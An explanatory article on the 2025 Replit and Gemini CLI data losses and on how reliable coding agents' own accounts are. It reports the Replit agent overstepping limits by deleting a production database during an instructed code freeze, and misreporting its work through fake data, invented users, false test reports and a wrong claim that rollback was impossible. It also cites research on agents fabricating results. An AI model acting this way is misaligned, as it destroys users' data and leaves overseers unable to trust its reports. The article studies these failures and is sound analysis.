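# The 2025 Replit and Gemini CLI data losses and the agents' own accounts of them

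## How coding agents act and what they can report about it

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a technology investor who was using the agent to build an application. It then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers* recounts that, days later, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI destroyed files belonging to Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security firm Cyware, after file moves that it had reported as successful.

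A coding agent is a program in which a language model chooses commands, has them run on a computer and reads the results before choosing the next ones. People use these agents to write and repair software, and often let them work alone, then read a report at the end. After a failure, the agent will also produce an account of what it did, why it did it and what can be recovered. Lemkin and Gupta both had such an account when they had to decide what to do next. How much to trust the account depends on where the information in it comes from, which depends on how the agent works.

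### One turn of a coding agent

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to act on a disk or a database. The harness is the ordinary software that runs the model's commands and returns their output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's agent Codex, and other coding agents work in broadly the same way. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the whole text to the model. The model replies with either a command or a message to the user. If it replies with a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times in one turn, which ends when the model replies with a message. All the information the model has about the session must fit in the context window, the text it can read at a given moment.

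An invented example will serve for the rest of this section. The owner of an online shop asks an agent to clear out test orders, and the model writes:

`psql shop -c "DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'test'"`

The program `psql` passes the quoted instruction to a database named `shop`. The database deletes every matching row and prints `DELETE 1206`. `psql` then exits with code 0, which by convention means success. The harness puts the output and the exit code into the context window. The model reads them and writes that it has removed 1,206 test orders.

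Now suppose the shop's software stores the label in capitals, as `TEST`. No row matches, and the output is `DELETE 0`. The exit code is still 0 because the database carried out a valid instruction. A model that checks only the exit code and ignores the row count will report a clean-up that never happened. The current documentation of Gemini CLI's *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)* lists the exit code and error output among the tool's return values, and advises checking them to determine whether a command succeeded. A model can't make these checks if its harness cuts the output short or drops the exit code.

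*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a clear failure signal affects a model's honesty about a failed lookup. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to look up values, such as an account balance, through a tool that never returned a usable one. An answer was classed as dishonest if it presented a value anyway or gave a false reason for withholding it. "Dishonest" is a strong word for some of these answers, which merely passed on the useless content as if it were the value. When the tool's reply carried the label "status: error", no answer was dishonest. When it carried "status: ok" and a redaction mark in place of the value, 45.3% were. Adding one sentence to the prompt, requiring the model to declare the retrieval OK or FAILED before answering, cut the overall rate from 14.10% to 0.87%. The study tested single lookups, not long command-line sessions,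 but `DELETE 0` with exit code 0 similarly signals success when nothing has been deleted.

Once a model has taken a bad result for a good one, later steps tend to build on it. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6 and 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident fabrication, and the agents had accepted the bad data before any retry. The remedy is a read-after-write check, in which the agent reads the disk or database after a change to confirm that the change happened. In the shop, one more command to count the remaining test orders would be enough. Outside checks also seem to help. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims of completion with the state of the systems they worked on. On one benchmark, the rate of false claims was 44 to 52% where the agent acted alone and 3% where an independent process could verify its actions, though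 these are too few settings to be sure of the cause.

### Databases, saved states and freezes

The production database holds the live data that an application's real users depend on. Developers normally keep a separate development database, filled with invented or copied records, where a mistake does little harm. Richard Bird, chief security officer at Singulr AI, counts this separation among the "foundational application development principles" in comments CPO Magazine quoted on the Replit loss. This separation protects the live data only if the agent's connection details lead to the development database. The shop command doesn't show which of the two databases `shop` refers to.

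Rollback means returning an application or database to an earlier saved state. A database can be restored from a snapshot, which is a complete copy from one moment. If the system also keeps a running record of later changes, an operator can rebuild the database as it stood at a chosen minute. Rolling back code is a separate operation. A tool such as Git keeps the history of program files, and restoring an earlier version of those files does not bring back deleted database records. The database language SQL also has a `ROLLBACK` command, but it only cancels changes that the database has not yet made final. Even a successful rollback to a saved state usually discards whatever users entered afterward.

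The location of saved states also matters, because an agent that can delete a database and its snapshots with one set of credentials can remove both the data and the means of restoring it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a database incident in which the same failure could affect both the live data and the recovery data.

*An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database, then apologized* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Replit's agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, a period in which a team allows no changes. The freeze was a written instruction to the agent, which enters the context window as more text. This makes a forbidden command less likely, but if the model still writes `DELETE`, the harness runs it, because no part of the system checks the command against the instruction first.

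A technical lock removes some of an agent's capabilities, whereas a warning in the prompt, as Jarmak puts it, "removes none of them". Gemini CLI has a setting that allows only commands beginning with listed prefixes, such as `git` or `npm`. The harness splits chained commands and blocks the whole chain if any part is not on the list. A database account with read-only rights would stop the shop command whatever the model wrote. But a lock may not cover every tool. According to Bolin, Codex's sandbox covers its own shell tool, while tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits.

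### What an account consists of

Suppose the shop command did reach the production database, and the orders marked `test` came from real buyers in a trial promotion. When the owner asks what happened, the agent writes, "I deleted 1,206 orders. They cannot be recovered. I assumed I was connected to the development database."

The owner can check the agent's sentence about the deletion against the log, where the harness recorded the command and its output. The model can usually reread the same record, so it has a fair chance of getting this right. But when a conversation exceeds a set limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and the model may then describe steps whose details it can no longer read. The log can also confirm that an agent took an action without confirming that the action had the effect the agent claimed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding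 Agents* (2026) includes a case in which an agent added code and asserted that this "ensures tables exist" in a database. The agent had made the edit, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors.

Omission is probably the more common problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' reports with the logs of 5,851 real developer sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and a reader with only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the log. Summaries are meant to leave some things out, but the reports were no more complete in sessions that later needed human correction.

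"They cannot be recovered" is a claim about what the system can do, and the log is little help in checking it. The context window holds a command and a row count, but not whether the hosting company takes nightly snapshots, unless somebody put that information there. The model can draw on its training to make a general statement about databases, which may be true of a bare installation but not of this shop's database. To find out, the owner has to read the host's documentation or try a restore, preferably into an empty second database so that the attempt doesn't destroy more data.

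The remark about the development database is a claim that an assumption led the model to issue the command. That assumption appears in the log only if the model wrote it down before acting. Otherwise, supporting the claim would require access to the computation that produced the command. The Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked" is also a claim about what caused its actions.

Any of the agent's statements could be a confabulation, meaning a plausible claim made without the knowledge to support it and without intent to deceive. The owner can check the agent's claims about the deletion and the recovery, but there may be no record for checking its claims about the cause.

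### Whether a model can state its own reasons

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that a model's explanation comes from a separate, later computation that starts from the answer already given. This computation isn't guaranteed to draw on whatever drove the answer, and may instead reconstruct a plausible story. People do this too. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 experiments, in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

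Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, looked for a measurable trace of self-knowledge. They gave 18 models yes-or-no questions, for instance whether a patient with certain traits has heart disease, and collected an answer and an explanation. A second model then had to predict how the first would answer a similar case that differed in one or two traits. It predicted once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

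(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%, so their explanations helped predict their behavior.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Models therefore have a small edge in explaining themselves, but the unrelated model's explanations provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Between 5 and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictor models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the pedestrians' genders were swapped. These were brief classification tasks in which nobody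 accused the model of anything.

Even the small edge is open to dispute. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined earlier experiments that seemed to show models reading their own internal states. In one, a prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, such as the capital of France, and the model had to sort cases into three classes by how strongly its internal activity reflected each version. Gemma 3 27B scored 48% on one form of this task. A simple classifier given only two names from the question, and no access to the model's inner layers, scored 57%. The model could therefore have been working from the wording alone.

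Singh and colleagues also revisited Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), in which Anthropic's Claude models sometimes detected that the experimenter had tampered with their internal activity. They could not test Claude itself in this way, so they used four openly available models and added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models frequently reported tampering in these trials as well, which suggests that they can detect something unusual but not identify what it is.

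### Whether asking "why" is any use

Programmers in a Hacker News discussion of the Gemini CLI loss, reproduced on the site frontpage, disagreed about whether it is useful to ask a coding agent why it did something. A commenter called chowells saw no point, because the agent would only "roleplay how human might answer that question" and its answer would never have predictive power. Another, gpm, agreed that the tools have no insight into themselves but pointed out that they can reread the context window. Some products hide that text from the user, and it is often too long for a person to read. A model can read it quickly and guess what went wrong, such as a command whose failure never reached the model or output that the harness cut short. gpm answered the objection that the same model had just failed with the same text by saying that working out the right action and diagnosing a wrong one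 are different tasks.

A third commenter, nullc, expected the diagnosis to be plausible but unrelated to the real cause, and proposed testing this by inventing a transcript, asking the model why it did those things, and watching it make up reasons. The experiments support this prediction only in part. When Lindsey put a word into Claude's answer and asked whether Claude had meant to say it, the model typically called the word an accident. When Lindsey also planted the matching concept in its earlier internal activity, it called the word intentional. In a pilot in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 rejected 99 of 100 false claims about which of two texts it had preferred, with its real choice still in the conversation. In one case where its preference had been weak, it accepted the false claim and wrote a new justification for it.

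Whether an agent can report why it acted depends largely on whether the reason was ever in the text. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model was told to choose secretly among ten options. The model made no choice, and its later answers were spread over the ten. When a particular secret choice was first written into the context, the model put about 99.9% of its answer probability on that option. So if the shop's agent had noted before acting that it took the database for the development copy, both the agent and the owner could find the note later. Otherwise, there may be no stored reason to retrieve.

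On this evidence, chowells goes too far in denying all predictive power, and gpm's more modest claim holds up. gpm uses the answer as a hint about where to look, and concedes that a person would do the job better but more slowly. Outsiders' explanations did well in the tests by Mayne and colleagues, so a second model given the log would probably be nearly as useful as the one that ran the command.

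How the user asks may also matter. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke argues that each admission of failure becomes part of the text the model continues, and so makes its later output more like that of an incompetent assistant, but he offers no measurements. Models do seem ready to accept blame, however. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models explained a mistaken judgment in 603 sessions, and they attributed the error to the text or the set-up in only four of the explanations. Goedecke advises correcting the model matter-of-factly or starting afresh. According to his reading of Lemkin's posts, Lemkin instead pressed the Replit agent on its mistakes until it admitted to making things up.

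## Replit, July 2025: the database deletion and the agent's confession

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who build and sell business software. In July 2025 he set out to make a commercial application without hiring a programmer. He used Replit, where a user describes an application in ordinary language and a coding agent writes it. This practice is called vibe coding. Lemkin posted about the project almost daily, with screenshots of the agent's messages, and nearly everything the public knows about the episode comes from those posts. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

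### Nine days of work, 10 to 18 July

Lemkin wanted a database of contacts at software companies. In SaaStr's *The brutal truth about "vibe coding" your way to production*, he admits that he should have started with a simple contact list instead of trying to build a full customer-management system with relationship mapping and automatic data enrichment. SaaStr's later *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer* describes his first project as a matchmaking platform for founders and vice presidents.

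Lemkin's experiment began on 10 July, going by TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, which dates day 4 to 13 July and day 8 to 17 July. When he wrote an early post, SaaStr's *Vibe Coding Is the Future*, he was two and a half days and $200 into the project and thought it was 5 to 10% finished. By day 7 he was calling Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. SaaStr's *How I learned to stop worrying and love the vibe coding bill* reports that he had by then spent $607.70 in three and a half days on top of a $25 monthly plan, and more than $200 in the day before he wrote. He expected to spend $8,000 a month, which he considered a bargain compared with the $50,000 to $150,000 he estimated for a development team. He put his chances of finishing at 50%.

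The agent was producing false data well before the deletion. By day 4 it had invented people, written fake reports and begun overwriting real entries with made-up ones, according to Gil in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*. It had also built a parallel, fake algorithm that made the application appear to work. On day 7 the agent described itself as "lazy and deceptive". On 17 July Lemkin complained that the agent had spent the day covering up bugs with fake data and, worst of all, "lying about our unit test" (a unit test is a small program that checks whether one part of the code works). heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the agent wrote a performance report that wrongly showed almost every system as working.

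Lemkin later put the number of fictional people at 4,000. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) describes these records as apparently part of an attempt to mask the deletion, but the dates suggest otherwise. The agent was inventing people by day 4, and Lemkin's complaint of 17 July was about hidden bugs. The confusion is understandable because Lemkin's own retelling mentions the deletion and the "replacement data" together and does not date the 4,000 records.

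Lemkin had also ordered a code freeze. He gave the agent eleven separate warnings in capital letters, by his count in SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. The standing instructions in `replit.md` included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" and, as quoted in Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database*, a requirement to show every proposed change first. None of these instructions restricted what the agent could run. Replit at the time used one database for previewing, testing and live use, which Lemkin says never occurred to him.

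Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again* reports that a little over a day after his enthusiastic post of 16 July, Lemkin wrote that there would be "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted his database since his last session. On Friday 18 July he announced that Replit had gone rogue during the freeze and deleted the entire database. Gil calls this day 8, while Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* calls it day 9, which fits TechTarget's dates.

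### The confession, claim by claim

The agent's account changed during the conversation. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent's first message about the loss. In it, the agent wrote that the system had worked at Lemkin's last login but "now the database appears empty", and inferred that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data".

The agent then took the blame, writing that it had made "a catastrophic error in judgment" and had run `npm run db:push` without permission "because I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". It said it had thought the command was safe because Drizzle had reported "No changes detected". Drizzle is a tool that keeps a database's structure matched to a description in the program's code. A push compares the two and changes the database where they differ.

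When Lemkin questioned it further, the agent confirmed that it had deleted the entire production database during the freeze, listed its offences in bullet points and counted the lost records. It also wrongly told him that rollback was impossible. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, but his statement, as Fortune quotes it, does not name the command. The table lists each claim about the deletion separately.

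| Claim | Kind of claim | Independent evidence | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ran `npm run db:push` without permission | Action | No published log; Masad confirmed a deletion, not this command | Plausible, unconfirmed |
| Drizzle had reported "No changes detected" | Tool output | No published log | Unconfirmed, and hard to reconcile with a destructive push |
| It broke the freeze | Action against an instruction | Lemkin's account of his warnings; Masad's confirmation of the deletion | Yes |
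| It saw empty query results | Observation | Lemkin also suspected a loss between sessions | Probably |
| It "panicked" | Cause | None | Unsupported |
| It destroyed "all production data" | Effect | Masad confirmed a deletion; Lemkin got the data back | Partly: the loss was real but temporary |
| It destroyed "months of work" | Size of the loss | Lemkin's dated posts | No: about nine days |
| It wiped the "codebase" (the word in Gil's headline) | Size of the loss | Lemkin and Masad both describe lost data | No: the loss was a database |
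| It deleted 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies | Count | SaaStr repeats the figures without describing a separate count | Plausible, unconfirmed |
| The severity was 95 out of 100 | Rating | No defined scale | Neither true nor false |

"Months of work" is the easiest claim to refute, since Lemkin put in more than 100 hours over nine days, or about eleven hours a day. The years SaaStr had spent collecting its contacts are a weak defense of the phrase, because the agent called it "your work" in a conversation about this project, and Lemkin doesn't say that the contacts existed only in this database. The phrase reads like a stock expression from human apologies for lost data. Lemkin also overstated the project's length when he later said he had been obsessed with it for "a month".

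Gil's headline refers to a codebase, but the article describes a lost database, as do the passages of the confession that 80 Level and Tom's Hardware quote. A codebase is the set of program files, which a database push doesn't delete and which a user would recover differently from a database. The agent did write that it had "broke[n] the system", which is vaguer and may have encouraged the broader reading. An application with an empty database can look completely broken while its code is intact.

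The record counts in the confession may be less reliable than their specificity suggests. If the database was empty when Lemkin asked, the agent couldn't have obtained them by counting rows then. It must have taken them from earlier text in its context window or from a saved copy, or made them up. Earlier text seems the most likely source, since an agent that had worked on the application for days would probably have seen the totals. Even correct totals would not establish how many of the records described real people, because the agent had been adding fictional ones. Lemkin says the lost data was real.

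The database was "production" in the sense that Replit would have served the live application from it, but there is no sign that customers depended on it. The Stack considered the word rather grand for a pet project. heise online reports Lemkin's clarification that the app was a demo, though it contained real data, and he later wrote that it never shipped.

### Whether the database was already empty

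In its confession, the agent says it ran the command because the database appeared empty, and also that the command destroyed the data. If the database was already empty, the command could not have destroyed the data.

Several details suggest that the data was gone before the agent ran the push it confessed to. In his first public reaction, Lemkin suspected a deletion between sessions. According to Fast Company, as quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he ordered the freeze and then returned to find the records erased. The agent also recalled that he immediately wrote "No", "Stop" and "You didn't even ask", which would mean that he was present when it ran the push. On this reading, Lemkin came back, the agent found the database empty and ran the push, and he objected to a command that came too late to have caused the loss.

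The Drizzle message supports the same conclusion. Drizzle prints "No changes detected" when the tables already match the description in the code, so a push has nothing to alter. When a push does threaten data, Drizzle normally asks first. In the help thread *push not detecting existing constraint and then failing with error*, a push tried to add a uniqueness rule to a table with 29 items, although the developer had found the rule already in place. Drizzle asked whether to truncate the table, meaning delete all its rows. An agent can answer yes, or run the command with an option that skips the question, but "No changes detected" would be an unexpected message just before a push that wiped out thousands of records.

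The message is also an odd reason for running the command, because Drizzle prints it during a push, after making the comparison. Either the agent had run an earlier push, or it explained its decision with a message it read only after running the command.

One sequence would fit all of these statements, though it is conjecture. An earlier push, or some other command, may have rebuilt the tables and left them empty. The agent's next queries would then have returned nothing, and a second push would have found the structure correct and reported no changes. In that case, the agent caused the loss, as Masad confirmed, but confessed to the wrong command. This sequence explains the Drizzle message better than the confession does.

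The "empty queries" may also have come before the deletion. A query can return nothing from a database that still has its records if it searches for the wrong thing or if the application is connected to the wrong place. In a thread on Replit's forum, *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a user describes how Replit "lost" a production database by connecting to a different one. The user needed eight hours to convince the agent of the mistake and recover the right database. If Lemkin's agent misread a similar result while the records were still there, a later push could have destroyed them. SaaStr's account also puts the destructive commands after the empty queries, but it seems to rely on the agent's own explanation.

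An agent's statements about what a push did are also unreliable in general. Another forum user, in *PostgreSQL Database Migrations*, complains that the agent often runs `db:push` and proceeds as if the database had changed when it had not. This is the reverse of Lemkin's case, but the cause would be the same failure to check the database after the command.

`npm run db:push` runs whatever command the project's settings file lists under `db:push`. That is normally a Drizzle push, but an agent that writes the settings file can change it. Lemkin did not publish the file, so readers can't be certain from the script's name which command ran.

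Researchers have since reconstructed the deletion in different ways. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) represents it as a `DROP DATABASE` command, which removes a whole database at once. The paper rebuilds the event from a public incident record, marks the model's reasoning as opaque and states that the result is not a primary trace. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, built their version around a test suite that shared the production database, so running the tests wiped the data. They note that a replication can't draw on the company's logs. The public evidence doesn't show whether a schema push, a `DROP DATABASE` command or a careless test run deleted the data, and each would call for a different repair.

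Replit's records might settle the order of events. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* lists what an insurer would want before paying for such a loss: the prompts, the record of executed commands, the database operations, the rollback state, the agent's outputs and any human approvals. With timestamps, the database operations alone would show whether the rows disappeared before or after the push. Gil reports that Replit's chief executive, Masad, promised a post-mortem "to determine exactly what happened", so two days after the deletion Masad did not treat the confession as a sufficient explanation.

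### How the questions shaped the answers

Tom's Hardware quotes the question that preceded the bullet-point confession: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The deletion, its extent, the lack of permission and the freeze were all asserted in the question, and the agent agreed with all four in much the same words.

Lemkin then asked the agent to score its own behavior, and it gave the 95 out of 100. He was asking it to rate a catastrophe, so the only open question was how large it was. The agent had no defined scale for the score, and a severe one followed naturally from a conversation in which it had already called its conduct catastrophic. An accurate rating of the damage would have depended on whether the data could be recovered, and the agent was wrong about that.

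The agent had also made confessions before the deletion. It called itself deceptive on day 7, and on day 8, at Lemkin's request, it wrote an apology email that he said contained lies or half-truths. If those exchanges, or a summary of them, were still in its context window, they may have made further confessions more likely, as Goedecke's argument about scolding a model implies. But a single conversation can't show what the agent would have written under calmer questioning.

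Leading questions probably don't explain the whole confession. According to heise online, the agent made its admission about `db:push` before a further inquiry led it to confirm a total deletion, so the question about the freeze did not prompt it to mention the command. Lemkin may have prompted the admission with an earlier accusation that he didn't publish. Models can also reject a false premise, as DeepSeek-V3 usually did when the truth was still in its context. The questions more likely affected the scale and tone of the confession, moving the agent from saying the database "appears empty" for unknown reasons to saying "I destroyed all production data".

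It would have been more useful to ask the agent which commands had run against the database since the last login and what each had printed. The agent could have answered by rereading its context. Lemkin could then have checked that answer against the log, whereas he had no such way to check an answer to "Why did you panic?"

### Lying or confabulation

Lemkin used the word "lying" from the first week. In a LinkedIn video, he said the agent had been lying to him all weekend and "finally admitted it lied on purpose", according to a Cybernews report reproduced in AI Incident Database's *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025).

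The case for saying that the agent lied rests mostly on what happened before the deletion. To lie is to assert something one believes to be false in order to make somebody else believe it. An agent that runs a failing test has the failure in its context window, so if it then reports a pass, it contradicts information it had. The fake algorithm and the invented people both made unfinished work look finished, whereas random errors would sometimes have made the application look worse than it was. The false reports also continued after Lemkin objected to them.

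The agent's admission that it lied "on purpose" adds very little to this case. The agent was explaining the cause of its earlier output after being accused, and this explanation deserves no more trust than "I panicked". If the agent habitually lies, that is another reason not to rely on its confession.

Torsten Volk, an analyst whom TechTarget quotes, argues instead that such a model "does not know what it doesn't know" and predicts what sounds right. That fits the agent's statements about recovery. SaaStr itself says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback, so it lacked the knowledge it would have needed to lie about them. In a post that 80 Level quotes, Lemkin asked both why Replit had "lied" and why it did not know how the feature worked, but if it didn't know, it wasn't lying about it. The agent's claim that it panicked also fits confabulation,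 because it gives a familiar human motive where no record of a motive exists.

The agent's report of the test results is harder to classify. If the agent read a failure and reported a success, "lying" is a reasonable description and "confabulation" is too generous, because the agent knew the test had failed. But Lemkin's posts don't establish that it ran the test at all. If it skipped the test and wrote the report that usually follows a finished task, it made an unfounded claim, which is a different fault and perhaps a more common one. The log would show which of these happened.

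SaaStr says that the agent tried to conceal the deletion. This claim probably rests on the agent's early message that "something happened" to the data. That message would be deceptive if the agent's context already contained the command that emptied the database. It would be an honest guess if the command had dropped out of the context or had run in a process whose output never reached the model. The message was also more cautious than anything in the confession that followed, since it reported an empty database without stating a cause.

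Lemkin softened his wording within days and began putting "lied" in quotation marks. He told Fortune that all AIs "lie" and that this is "as much a feature as a bug". He said that if he had known this earlier, he would have challenged the agent when it said it had deleted the database, and would have found that the agent was wrong.

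## The rollback that was called impossible, and Replit's response

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that Replit's built-in rollback did not work on databases and that it had destroyed all the database versions. Of its false statements, this was the most likely to make him lose the data. Lemkin believed it and wrote "No ability to rollback" in a public post, which Analytics India Magazine quotes. He then tried the rollback, and it worked.

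### From the deletion to the recovery

Lemkin's posts suggest that he believed the agent for little more than a day at most, and perhaps for only a few hours. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces the posts with their dates. In one from 18 July, headed day 9, he wrote that by the previous evening he had rewritten the app's core pages with the agent, and that it then deleted the database. That puts the deletion late on 17 July, and probably explains why some reports date it to day 8 and others to day 9. The post announcing that the rollback had worked is also dated 18 July.

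SaaStr later wrote that the false claim "nearly convinced us our data was permanently lost". This understates the claim's effect, because Lemkin had announced that the loss was final and later told Fortune that he had relied on the agent's word.

It isn't clear why Lemkin tried the rollback anyway. Masad wrote that he had contacted Lemkin on the morning of Friday, 18 July, to offer help, so somebody at Replit may have pointed him to the feature, or he may have learned of it from replies to his posts. In *Remediation*, an essay on recovering from agents' mistakes, Vanlightly writes that Lemkin "went against that advice". This suggests that Lemkin deliberately tested the agent's claim, but Vanlightly gives no evidence about his reasons.

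The published accounts also disagree about how the data was recovered. ITPro credits the rollback feature and quotes a post by Lemkin saying so. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data "manually", and Gil also writes that Lemkin retrieved it himself. Fast Company, as quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit with the recovery, and according to SFist, Replit confirmed that the data was restored from a backup.

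Lemkin's post is the best evidence because he wrote it just after seeing what it describes. "Manually" most likely means that a person, rather than the agent, performed the rollback. None of these accounts describes him re-entering more than a thousand records by hand, which he could hardly have done in a day. The versions that credit Replit or a backup also fit his, since a rollback restores a saved state that Replit keeps. It is unclear whether Replit's staff took part.

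### What rollback covered in July 2025

The Stack checked Replit's quick-start documentation and found that the agent's claim was wrong. The agent automatically created checkpoints, or saved states of the app, as it worked. A rollback returned the app to an earlier checkpoint and discarded everything after it, including "any database changes".

Replit (2025) had announced the feature about two months earlier, on 16 May 2025, as "time travel" through a project's history and a way to "recover from missteps". In *Replit App History*, Soto (2025), writing for Neon, which supplied the databases behind Replit's apps, explained how the database part works. Neon records every change to a database and typically keeps that history for up to seven days. When a user chooses a checkpoint, Replit asks Neon for a branch, which is a version of the database as it stood at that checkpoint. Neon can create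 a branch almost instantly because it doesn't copy all the data. The user can then preview the old app, connected to the branch, without touching the live database. If the user goes ahead with the rollback, Replit makes the branch the app's current database and restores the code to match.

Given this design, the agent's claim to have destroyed every version was implausible from the start. Neon records a command that empties the tables as one more change in its history and keeps the earlier versions. Destroying those versions would have required deleting the history, and the schema push the agent confessed to does not do that.

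If Lemkin had believed the claim for another week, it could have become true, because the version from before the deletion would probably have dropped out of Neon's seven-day history.

The quick-start documentation said rollback affected the "entire development environment", which could be read as excluding production. This made no difference for Lemkin, because his app used one database for both development and production. The distinction matters now because, according to Replit's current guide to data recovery, a checkpoint rollback "never touches your production database", and users restore that database with a separate tool. An agent that repeated the July claim about a production database today would be right about checkpoint rollback but wrong to conclude that the data was gone.

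The Stack suggested that Lemkin had failed to read the manual. That is partly fair, since the answer was public and short. But Replit offers its agent to people who don't program, and the obvious way for them to learn how the product works is to ask the agent.

### Why an agent can mistake a recoverable loss for a permanent one

Lemkin's agent could see almost nothing of the system for restoring the data. The rollback was a control in Replit's interface, meant for the user, and the saved versions were in Neon's storage. Querying the database would have revealed neither, because an empty table looks the same whether or not Neon holds an earlier copy. At most, the agent could properly have written that it knew of no way to restore the data with its own tools.

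Masad confirmed that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation. This explains why it lacked information about rollbacks, but not why its answer was confident. SFist reports that Replit attributed the false claim that a rollback was impossible to "hallucination", which names the error without explaining it. The model may have repeated what is generally true of databases without backups.

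According to Soto, restoring a Replit checkpoint also returns the agent's memory to its state at that moment. Even if Lemkin had successfully rolled back a database the week before, the agent would probably have had no record of it.

Vanlightly argues that recovery should not depend on the agent that caused the damage, because the failures that lead to a mistake also interfere with its repair. He recommends borrowing techniques from databases and file systems, such as logging every operation before applying it, keeping old versions that later changes can't overwrite, and holding read-only backups. Replit already had much of this, including a working recovery system separate from the agent. But Lemkin relied on the agent for information about that system, which was the weak point. SaaStr similarly recommended recovery procedures that companies verify for themselves.

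### Whether to try anyway

A made-up example shows how little hope a user needs before an attempt is worthwhile. Suppose 72 hours of work are at stake and trying a rollback takes 10 minutes. If *p* is the chance that it succeeds, the attempt saves 72 × *p* hours on average. It pays when that exceeds 10 minutes:

*p* > 10 ÷ (72 × 60) ≈ 0.0023, or about 0.23%

That is one chance in 432. Suppose the user put the chance of recovery at 50% before the agent called it impossible. Giving up would be the better choice only if the agent's statement were at least 431 times as likely when the data is gone as when it is recoverable. An agent with no information about the backups is about as likely to make that statement in either case, so it should barely change the user's estimate.

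The calculation counts time as the only loss from a failed attempt. If the rollback would also discard six hours of newer work, whether or not it restored the old data, the loss rises to 370 minutes and the break-even chance to about 8.6%. If the user first spends 20 minutes copying the newer work, the loss falls to 30 minutes and the break-even chance to 0.7%. Copying the current state first is therefore usually worth the delay, even when that state is damaged.

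How much data a mistaken restore can destroy depends on the method. Replit currently lets users restore a production database to any second within the retained history, which replaces the live data. They can then restore again to an earlier moment but not to a later one, so someone who picks a time two days too early loses two days of customers' entries unless there is a copy. With checkpoints, a user who has gone back too far can roll forward again, according to Replit's guide, although changes made after the rollback put the later checkpoints on a separate branch of history. Restoring a daily backup doesn't delete the current data, but only Replit's support staff can bring it back.

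The safest first step is to look at an earlier state of the database without restoring it. Replit now lets users open an earlier state of the production database in a read-only view and check whether it contains the missing rows. If somebody has changed the database's credentials, the history from before the change may not be viewable. Changing credentials is a natural reaction after an agent deletes a database, but a user who can safely wait should look at the history first.

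Lemkin had little to lose by rolling back the database, which was empty and had no customers adding to it. But restoring a checkpoint from that morning would have undone his recent rewrite of the code for the core pages. A rollback also returned the agent's conversation to its earlier state, so saving the agent's messages and the command output first helps anyone investigating what went wrong. Lemkin's screenshots preserved part of this record.

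### Replit's fixes

On 20 July, Masad publicly called the deletion "unacceptable", said a user could restore a whole project with one click, and promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem. He also announced several changes to the product. Lemkin replied the same day, "Mega improvements - love it!" The table compares the main changes, including one from 2026, with the three parts of the episode they might address.

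| Change | Released | The deletion | The false rollback claim | The "panic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases | From 21 July 2025 | Yes, for live data | No | No |
| Documentation access for the agent | 1 August 2025 | No | Largely | No |
| Suggestions of when to roll back | 8 August 2025 | No | Slightly | No |
| Plan mode | 5 September 2025 | In part | No | No |
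| Daily production backups | 4 September 2026 | No, but they limit the loss | No | No |

Separating the databases was the most important change. Tessl reports that it arrived on the Monday after Masad's post. New apps get two databases, and the agent works only on the development one by default. Replit also promised to move existing apps to this setup automatically, according to SaaStr. It redesigned its database pane to make the two databases easier to tell apart, according to its release notes, *August 1, 2025* (2025).

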